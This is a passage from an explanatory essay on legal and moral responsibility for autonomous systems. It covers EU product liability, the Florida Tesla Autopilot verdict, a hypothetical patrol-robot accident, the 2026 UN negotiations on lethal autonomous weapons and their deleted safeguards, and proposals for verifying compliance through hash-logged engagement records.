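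The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it may be enough for the victim to show that a defect was likely. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This defence may protect the makers of very new systems, although countries can restrict it.

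The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves. It therefore would not help an applicant whom the supermarket's recruitment software wrongly rejected. It also applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not to organisations that merely use a product badly.

The proposed AI liability directive would have made it easier to sue those users. If an employer had failed in its duty to oversee a high-risk system, for example, a court could in some cases have presumed that this failure caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims therefore depend on national law, and the victim usually has to prove both the fault and the causal link.

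### The Florida verdict against Tesla

An American jury has divided responsibility between a driver and the maker of an automated driving system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

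Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026). He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which prevented the system from braking. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent, according to Carscoops. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the roughly $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

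The verdict partly avoids a moral crumple zone. Elish quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, telling drivers in 2015 that they could almost take their hands off the wheel but could not give up responsibility. The jury held the driver mainly responsible, but it also held Tesla partly responsible. Its percentages are shares of legal fault and don't measure how much each party controlled the car. Jurors may have considered Tesla's advertising as well as the final seconds before the crash.

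Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), the company also relies on an agreement that it says limits the punitive award to three times the compensation. If that limit applies to Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million.

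In July, business groups asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict. They object to a duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or at least cut the punitive damages, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems stalled in March.

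Few such cases reach a jury. Tesla has settled several others, including one over a fatal 2023 crash into a fire engine in California, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential. A settlement can compensate a family quickly, but it produces no public finding about who was at fault.

### A patrol robot that injures a passer-by

Suppose a security company in an EU country uses twenty wheeled robots to patrol shopping centres, and one employee supervises them all from a control room. The robots learn to finish their rounds faster, and one starts cutting between parked cars. One evening in 2027, it knocks over a woman who is crouching to tie her child's shoe, and she breaks her wrist.

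The supervisor's screen showed an alarm when the robot was two metres from the woman. The robot was moving at 5 kilometres an hour, so the supervisor had about 1.4 seconds to find the right screen among twenty and press the stop button. Blaming the supervisor would be unfair. If the company dismissed the supervisor and kept the same staffing, she would be a clear example of a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

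Whether anyone else deserves blame depends on what they knew. Suppose another customer had reported a near miss with a crouching child, and the manufacturer's head of safety had postponed the repair until the next update. He could not have predicted this particular accident, but he knew about the danger and could have prevented the accident. The security company's manager may also be to blame if the instructions set a limit of five robots per supervisor.

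Suppose instead that the manufacturer had tested the robot with crouching people, nobody had reported a problem, and the company had followed the instructions. The robot failed because of an unusual combination of shadows and a reflective coat. Then there may be nobody to blame. The companies should still explain to the woman what happened and repair the fault, so there can be accountability and active responsibility even when nobody is culpable.

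Her legal claim can succeed in either version. If the robot reached the market after 9 December 2026, she can rely on the revised directive even though she didn't buy it. She would argue that people are entitled to expect a patrol robot not to run them over when they crouch. The robot's records could show when it detected her, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose them. If the manufacturer ignored a binding safety rule meant to prevent such accidents, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. One such rule is the Machinery Regulation's requirement to keep a learning machine within its defined task. In the second version, the manufacturer could try to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault.

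To claim against the security company, she would probably have to prove under national law that one supervisor for twenty robots was too few and that a second supervisor could have stopped the robot. The company could answer that, with 1.4 seconds' warning, no number of supervisors would have been fast enough. The withdrawn directive might have helped her with this part of the claim.

### Liability without control

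The law can make people pay for harm they did not control. In many countries, dog owners must pay for a bite they could not have foreseen, and employers must pay for their employees' mistakes at work. Legislatures can likewise assign liability for harm caused by an autonomous machine to whoever profits from it, can insure against the risk or is best placed to reduce it. Matthias's argument therefore does not show that victims must go without compensation.

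Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on liability alone. A rich company may treat compensation as a cost of doing business, and liability does not address dangerous conduct until it causes provable harm. The European Parliament's idea of giving robots their own legal status illustrates the problem. A robot with an insurance fund could pay the woman for her broken wrist, but it could not regret the accident or decide to hire another supervisor.

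Blame requires control, but not necessarily over the machine at the moment of harm. The head of safety controlled whether the robots stayed in service, and a commander controls whether she launches a weapon she does not understand. Most supposed responsibility gaps close when investigators also examine these earlier decisions, provided somebody kept records of them. A gap remains when everyone took reasonable care. In civilian life that may be acceptable, because the injured person can often still claim compensation.

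This reply works less well for weapons. Simpson and Müller's comparison with bridges depends on a society sharing the benefits of a technology as well as its risks, but civilians in an enemy country gain nothing from the weapon that endangers them. They usually cannot sue its manufacturer or the army that used it. If nobody had enough control over a strike to deserve blame, there may be no one who must answer to the victims, which makes human control more important in war than in a shopping centre.

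## Can the requirement be written into a treaty and verified?

Civilians harmed by an autonomous weapon can rarely sue anyone, so a lot depends on what states agree to do before an attack. Governments have discussed this since 2013 in the CCW, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In September 2026 they agreed on a detailed set of elements for an international instrument, but in November they could not agree to turn those elements into a treaty.

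### From informal meetings to a draft text

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. After further meetings, a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) began work in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, international humanitarian law applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons systems, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and people and machines may interact in various ways at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles are not binding and do not mention meaningful human control, so a government could accept all eleven without changing how its forces operate.

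In 2023 the parties gave the group a more ambitious task, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could work on the same text.

The group met for 30 days over three years, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. In late 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of comments. By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to use it as the basis for negotiations.

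### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, recorded what the group had provisionally accepted, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. It characterised a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Setting a weapon's target parameters, or using it only against objects, does not take it outside the definition, so a commander who tells a munition to look for one model of tank is still using a LAWS.

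The draft prohibited using LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. States would also refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply, except for a few for training and developing countermeasures.

For all other LAWS, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and listed five measures by which states should ensure it:

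- **Chain of command:** a person assesses the legal obligations, especially the effects of letting the system identify, select and engage targets, and takes ethical considerations into account.
- **Foreseeable effects:** the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- **No self-modification:** the system cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, for instance by learning during the flight.
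- **Deactivation:** people can switch the system off in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- **Place and target:** the system operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Most of these measures are limits that people set in advance, and none requires anyone to approve a strike. Under this draft, the commander with twenty anti-tank munitions could send them out if she restricted their search and could foresee the results. She might not need a way to call them back, since a munition that disarms itself when its battery runs low would arguably satisfy the measure on deactivation.

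The draft gave no figures for duration, area or number of strikes. It also introduced the five measures with "should", so even if the draft had become a treaty unchanged, a state could have ignored one of them without clearly breaking a rule.

### What counts as a LAWS in the final report

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" if the combination can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results and no human operator intervenes. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's analysis for EJIL: Talk!, compares this wording with the earlier drafts.

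Sari thinks the new wording, "operating together", is looser than the old wording, "functionally integrated". A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the old wording would have left the station out. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire. Under the new wording, every component that could contribute to an autonomous attack may be part of a LAWS, and states may then have to review its legality as they would a weapon's. The chair told the group that the new phrase meant the same as the old one but avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

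On the last evening, the chair also put on record how the group understood the paragraph, according to a machine-generated UN transcript. He said that the purpose a system was designed for is irrelevant and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". He then distinguished a category of targets, within which the system decides what to attack, from a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. Only a system given a category clearly meets the definition. The Pentagon's directive draws a similar line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

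These two explanations are hard to reconcile. The commander can send the twenty munitions to find and attack any tank of a certain model, or send them against a column she has already located. If the definition depends on capability, they are LAWS on both missions. If choosing a specific group of targets takes them outside the definition, they are LAWS only on the first. A future treaty would have to settle this, because a rule about producing LAWS requires a definition that does not change with each mission.

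### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, records delegates arguing over the word order of the draft's central phrase. During the final session, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". "Human" describes both nouns in the old version but may describe only "judgement" in the new one. Pakistan's delegate warned that a reader could conclude from the new wording that "a machine could control itself".

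Israel had objected to the old version because it could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Britain also preferred the new order. Its delegate argued that armed forces exercise control through limits on the equipment itself, not only through human mechanisms. Norway was "very skeptical" of the reversal because it regarded the old phrase as already a major concession, but it would accept the new order if the rest of the text made the human role clear.

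The rest of the text therefore mattered more than the phrase. The chair suggested that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Norway and Pakistan thought this might mean that a judgement before launch was enough. They and Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement while the system was running. Israel thought the chair's version went too far, because it might require a person to make a determination about each use.

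Suppose the commander learns, ten minutes after launch, that ambulances are entering the search area. Under the wording Norway supported, she would need some way to keep the munitions from attacking there if the law required her to reconsider. Under the chair's wording, her assessment before the launch might be enough. Israel's wording would require only that the use be lawful, without specifying who must judge that or when.

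Singapore's delegate objected that a duty to give effect to human judgement throughout the operation would be impossible to fulfil in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that its wording meant only that if the law calls for a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result at that point, and that it did not require constant control. This reply works for a munition that circles for twenty minutes, but it doesn't help a ship's crew who have 13 seconds to fire, because the relevant judgement for them is the earlier decision to switch on the automatic mode.

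The ICRC took a position that both sides could partly accept. Its delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

### What the negotiators removed

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, found that the final report dropped several safeguards that were in the June 2026 draft. The table shows the main changes.

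| Subject | Drafts of December 2025 and June 2026 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Separate prohibition removed |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States to refrain | Removed |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits on scale | Removed |
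| Ability to predict, trace and explain what the system does | Included in June | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed |

Israel opposed the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, according to 한겨레21. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm using the information available before an attack, but does not require the weapon's effects to be foreseeable for its use to be lawful. The United States thought the ban duplicated the general rule that lethal autonomous weapons systems must comply with the law. Austria answered that the provision reflected existing law and that nobody had challenged it in the earlier rounds.

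If the American delegation was right, the deletion changes little, because an attack with unforeseeable effects may be unlawful anyway. But with a separate ban, an army's lawyers would have known what to check before approving a weapon. Now they have to work that out from the general rule, and they could reach different answers, as Israel's argument shows.

Russia, India and Israel said that the meaning of terms such as "traceability" was unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham proposed defining traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye objected that nobody can expect absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it, but the terms were still dropped.

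The chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing. He explained on 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. He preferred to leave the matter to future negotiations.

한겨레21 reports that the rule that a system may not change its own mission was deleted. But some version of it seems to have survived at least until the last evening, when Türkiye's delegate was still commenting on a paragraph 36D about "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Paragraph 36 sets out the measures for exercising control, and its scope was among the most disputed points. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to present them as practical tools. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, since they were already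 general and set no thresholds.

The final text still contains more than the 2019 principles. It has an agreed characterisation, restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures for applying it. Governments judged the text very differently. The chair called it "a monumental result". Switzerland had described the 3 September draft as the minimum needed to move forward and warned against further cuts. Austria regretted that delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch considered the final text "significantly watered down" but a sufficient basis for negotiations.

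### Türkiye's recorded reading

Before the report was adopted, Türkiye's delegate read out a statement and asked for it to be included in the meeting's record. Türkiye would join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" of a weapon at every phase of its use. Türkiye also reads "must" in the report as describing only duties that a state already has.

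Few delegations would dispute the point about constant control. Norway, one of the strongest supporters of the human role, had proposed a sentence to the same effect.

The claim that there is no new standard is more ambiguous, because the ICRC also derives human control from existing law. The ICRC concludes that the law already obliges armed forces to limit where, when and against what they use these weapons. On Türkiye's reading, a state can accept the report without changing anything it does. The ICRC and Türkiye can therefore endorse the same paragraph while disagreeing about whether the commander may launch her munitions for six hours.

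Türkiye also pointed out that it has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains the detailed duties to take precautions and to review new weapons. The United States, Israel and India have not joined it either. Parts of the protocol bind these states as customary law, but Türkiye expressly declined to treat the report as evidence of customary law.

The statement matters mainly as a warning to later negotiators. If a treaty repeats the phrase without more detail, some parties will probably read it the same way. The statement does not bind other governments, and the report is not a treaty that courts would have to interpret.

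### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In September, Austria had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the convention, and warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Türkiye had said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

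Support for a treaty grew during the year. By early September, 76 states favoured moving to negotiations, including a majority (70) of the CCW's 128 parties. At the midpoint of the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number that wanted binding rules at 98. Under the consensus rule, neither level of support was enough to decide the matter.

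The conference decided that the experts should continue drafting rules until 2028 but did not agree to open negotiations on a protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The experts are to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding, so the main dispute returns to a group where the same governments sit. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree to American and Russian opposition.

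Switzerland had asked in September whether the text would let states move beyond their present deliberations to a next phase of work. By that standard, the conference made some progress, since the experts now have a deadline and rules to draft. Ziegler (2026) judges the outcome less favourably in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General had asked for binding rules by the end of 2026, and states will miss that date. Two days before the conference closed, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned governments that they had to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch had called for a mandate to begin negotiating a new law, and did not get one. The new mandate resembles the last one, which also left the nature of the instrument open, but the experts must now address its legal force instead of postponing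 the question. They could still fail to agree, or recommend a declaration.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has 193 members and can adopt resolutions by majority, so the same opponents cannot block them. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to informal consultations in New York open to states outside the CCW.

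In 2025, 156 states supported a third resolution at the committee stage, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The United States and Russia opposed it, though the United States had voted for the first. The version the UN General Assembly adopted called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Such resolutions are not binding, and the Review Conference did not proceed to negotiations.

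States that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after the CCW had failed to produce the bans they wanted. They could restore the provisions dropped in September. But Russia considers discussion in other forums counterproductive, and several of the states most likely to build autonomous weapons would probably stay away. Supporters would then have to rely on stigma, and on pressure from allies and suppliers, to influence the armies of states that had not joined.

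### The same weapon with different software

Even a well-drafted treaty would be hard to verify. Governments that gave up a useful weapon would want to know that their rivals had done the same. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and others could check the destruction by looking. Human control is harder to inspect because a munition that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

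Suppose an army owns 1,000 loitering munitions. In the supervised mode, an operator marks a vehicle on a screen before the munition dives. In the autonomous mode, the munition searches for vehicles by itself. The airframe, camera and warhead are the same in both modes, and a technician can change the mode with a software update. The army could therefore show inspectors that every munition had the supervised version and install the autonomous one the next day.

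Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and compare it with the fingerprint of the software in a munition captured later. A mismatch would show that the software was different, but not necessarily what the difference did. Inspectors could also require hardware that won't arm the warhead without a code from an operator. But an operator can send one code for a whole salvo, or an officer can preload the codes before a mission if the army expects jamming.

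Observers cannot easily recognise autonomy from an attack or its wreckage either, as with the reported cases in Libya and Ukraine.

The December draft left these problems to each state. Governments should review the legality of their own weapons, could share their practices voluntarily, and had to investigate possible violations through "effective internal mechanisms". It provided for no inspectors and no international body to receive complaints. Türkiye also stated that the final report should not be read as creating a duty to share source code or training data, which an inspector would probably want to see first.

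### Tamper-proof records of each engagement

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes a system for checking decisions instead of weapons.

1. For every strike, the control station records what the operator saw, who authorised the attack and when.
2. A computer calculates a *hash* from the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
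3. The army keeps the record secret and sends only the hash to an international body, which stores it with the date.
4. If somebody later alleges a violation, investigators ask for the record, recalculate the hash and compare it with the stored one.

The army cannot rewrite the record after a scandal without the change showing, and the international body learns very little in the meantime because nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash. The records would also help investigators judge how an operator made a decision. If an operator approved a strike two seconds after the picture appeared, that would be evidence that the operator exercised no real judgement. The US Senate committee's defence bill would require similar logs at national level.

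An army could leave some strikes out of its records. Suppose it carried out 2,000 strikes in a month, and 100 of them had no human approval and no record. If outside investigators identified 30 strikes at random from satellite images and asked for the records, they would have about a 79 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 100. Investigators can therefore detect omissions, but only if they can identify strikes independently and the army has to respond. The army might still explain a missing record by claiming that the enemy had destroyed the control station.

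False records are harder to detect. A hash proves that nobody has changed a file since its creation, but it doesn't prove that the file was true when it was created. Software could generate an approval in an officer's name at the moment of each strike. Investigators could look for suspicious patterns, such as an officer who approves attacks for 40 hours without a break, but a careful forger would avoid them.

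If jamming cuts contact with a munition and the munition then selects a target, the control station has no record of that choice, and the munition's own record is destroyed with it. Only the launch record remains, with the area, time and targets that the commander set.

That launch record would still be useful if the treaty limited the area and duration of an attack and the number of strikes. Investigators who found wreckage 15 kilometres outside the declared area, or evidence of a fifth strike where the commander had allowed three, could identify a breach without knowing what anybody was thinking. Such limits are therefore easier to verify than a requirement of judgement. A commander can still set them carelessly, and an army can lie about them, but physical evidence may contradict the lie.

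Treaties can work without strict verification. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and states have largely complied with it. But armies had little need for those lasers, whereas an army whose radio links are jammed gains a lot by letting its munitions choose their own targets. In a war with jamming, trust alone would probably not keep states compliant for long. Records would make cheating riskier and help honest armies show what they had done, though they could not guarantee compliance.

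### Whether vague wording is a defect

Vague terms are normal in the law of war. "Excessive" harm to civilians has no numerical threshold, but military manuals, lawyers and courts have given it some meaning, and few people would prefer a fixed number of permitted deaths. "Control and human judgement" could acquire meaning in the same way. A precise standard written in 2026 might also be out of date within a few years.

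A treaty can be more specific than a general phrase without setting out a table of figures. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper on what a new CCW protocol should contain, tried to define meaningful human control more exactly. They would require a high level of human control by default and allow less only in exceptions that states have agreed. Defence of a ship against incoming missiles might be one exception. Negotiators would then argue about a list of situations, which is easier than agreeing on one formula for all of them.

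Vagueness about the central phrase was probably worth accepting in the report of September 2026, because there would have been no common text without it and the report commits nobody to treating the phrase as final. The same wording would be a defect in a treaty, because governments could ratify it while holding opposite views of what it requires. The commander's six-hour search is a fair test of whether a rule is ready to sign, since the parties should be able to say whether their own rule permits it.

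The deletions are harder to defend as concessions made to reach agreement, because neither the limit on the number of engagements nor the duty to make a system's behaviour traceable depends on a particular theory of judgement. They were also among the few provisions that outsiders could have checked. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covers the number of engagements, so the experts can restore the limit without reopening the dispute about control. They could also replace "traceability", whose meaning three delegations found unclear, with a duty to record every launch and the limits set for it.
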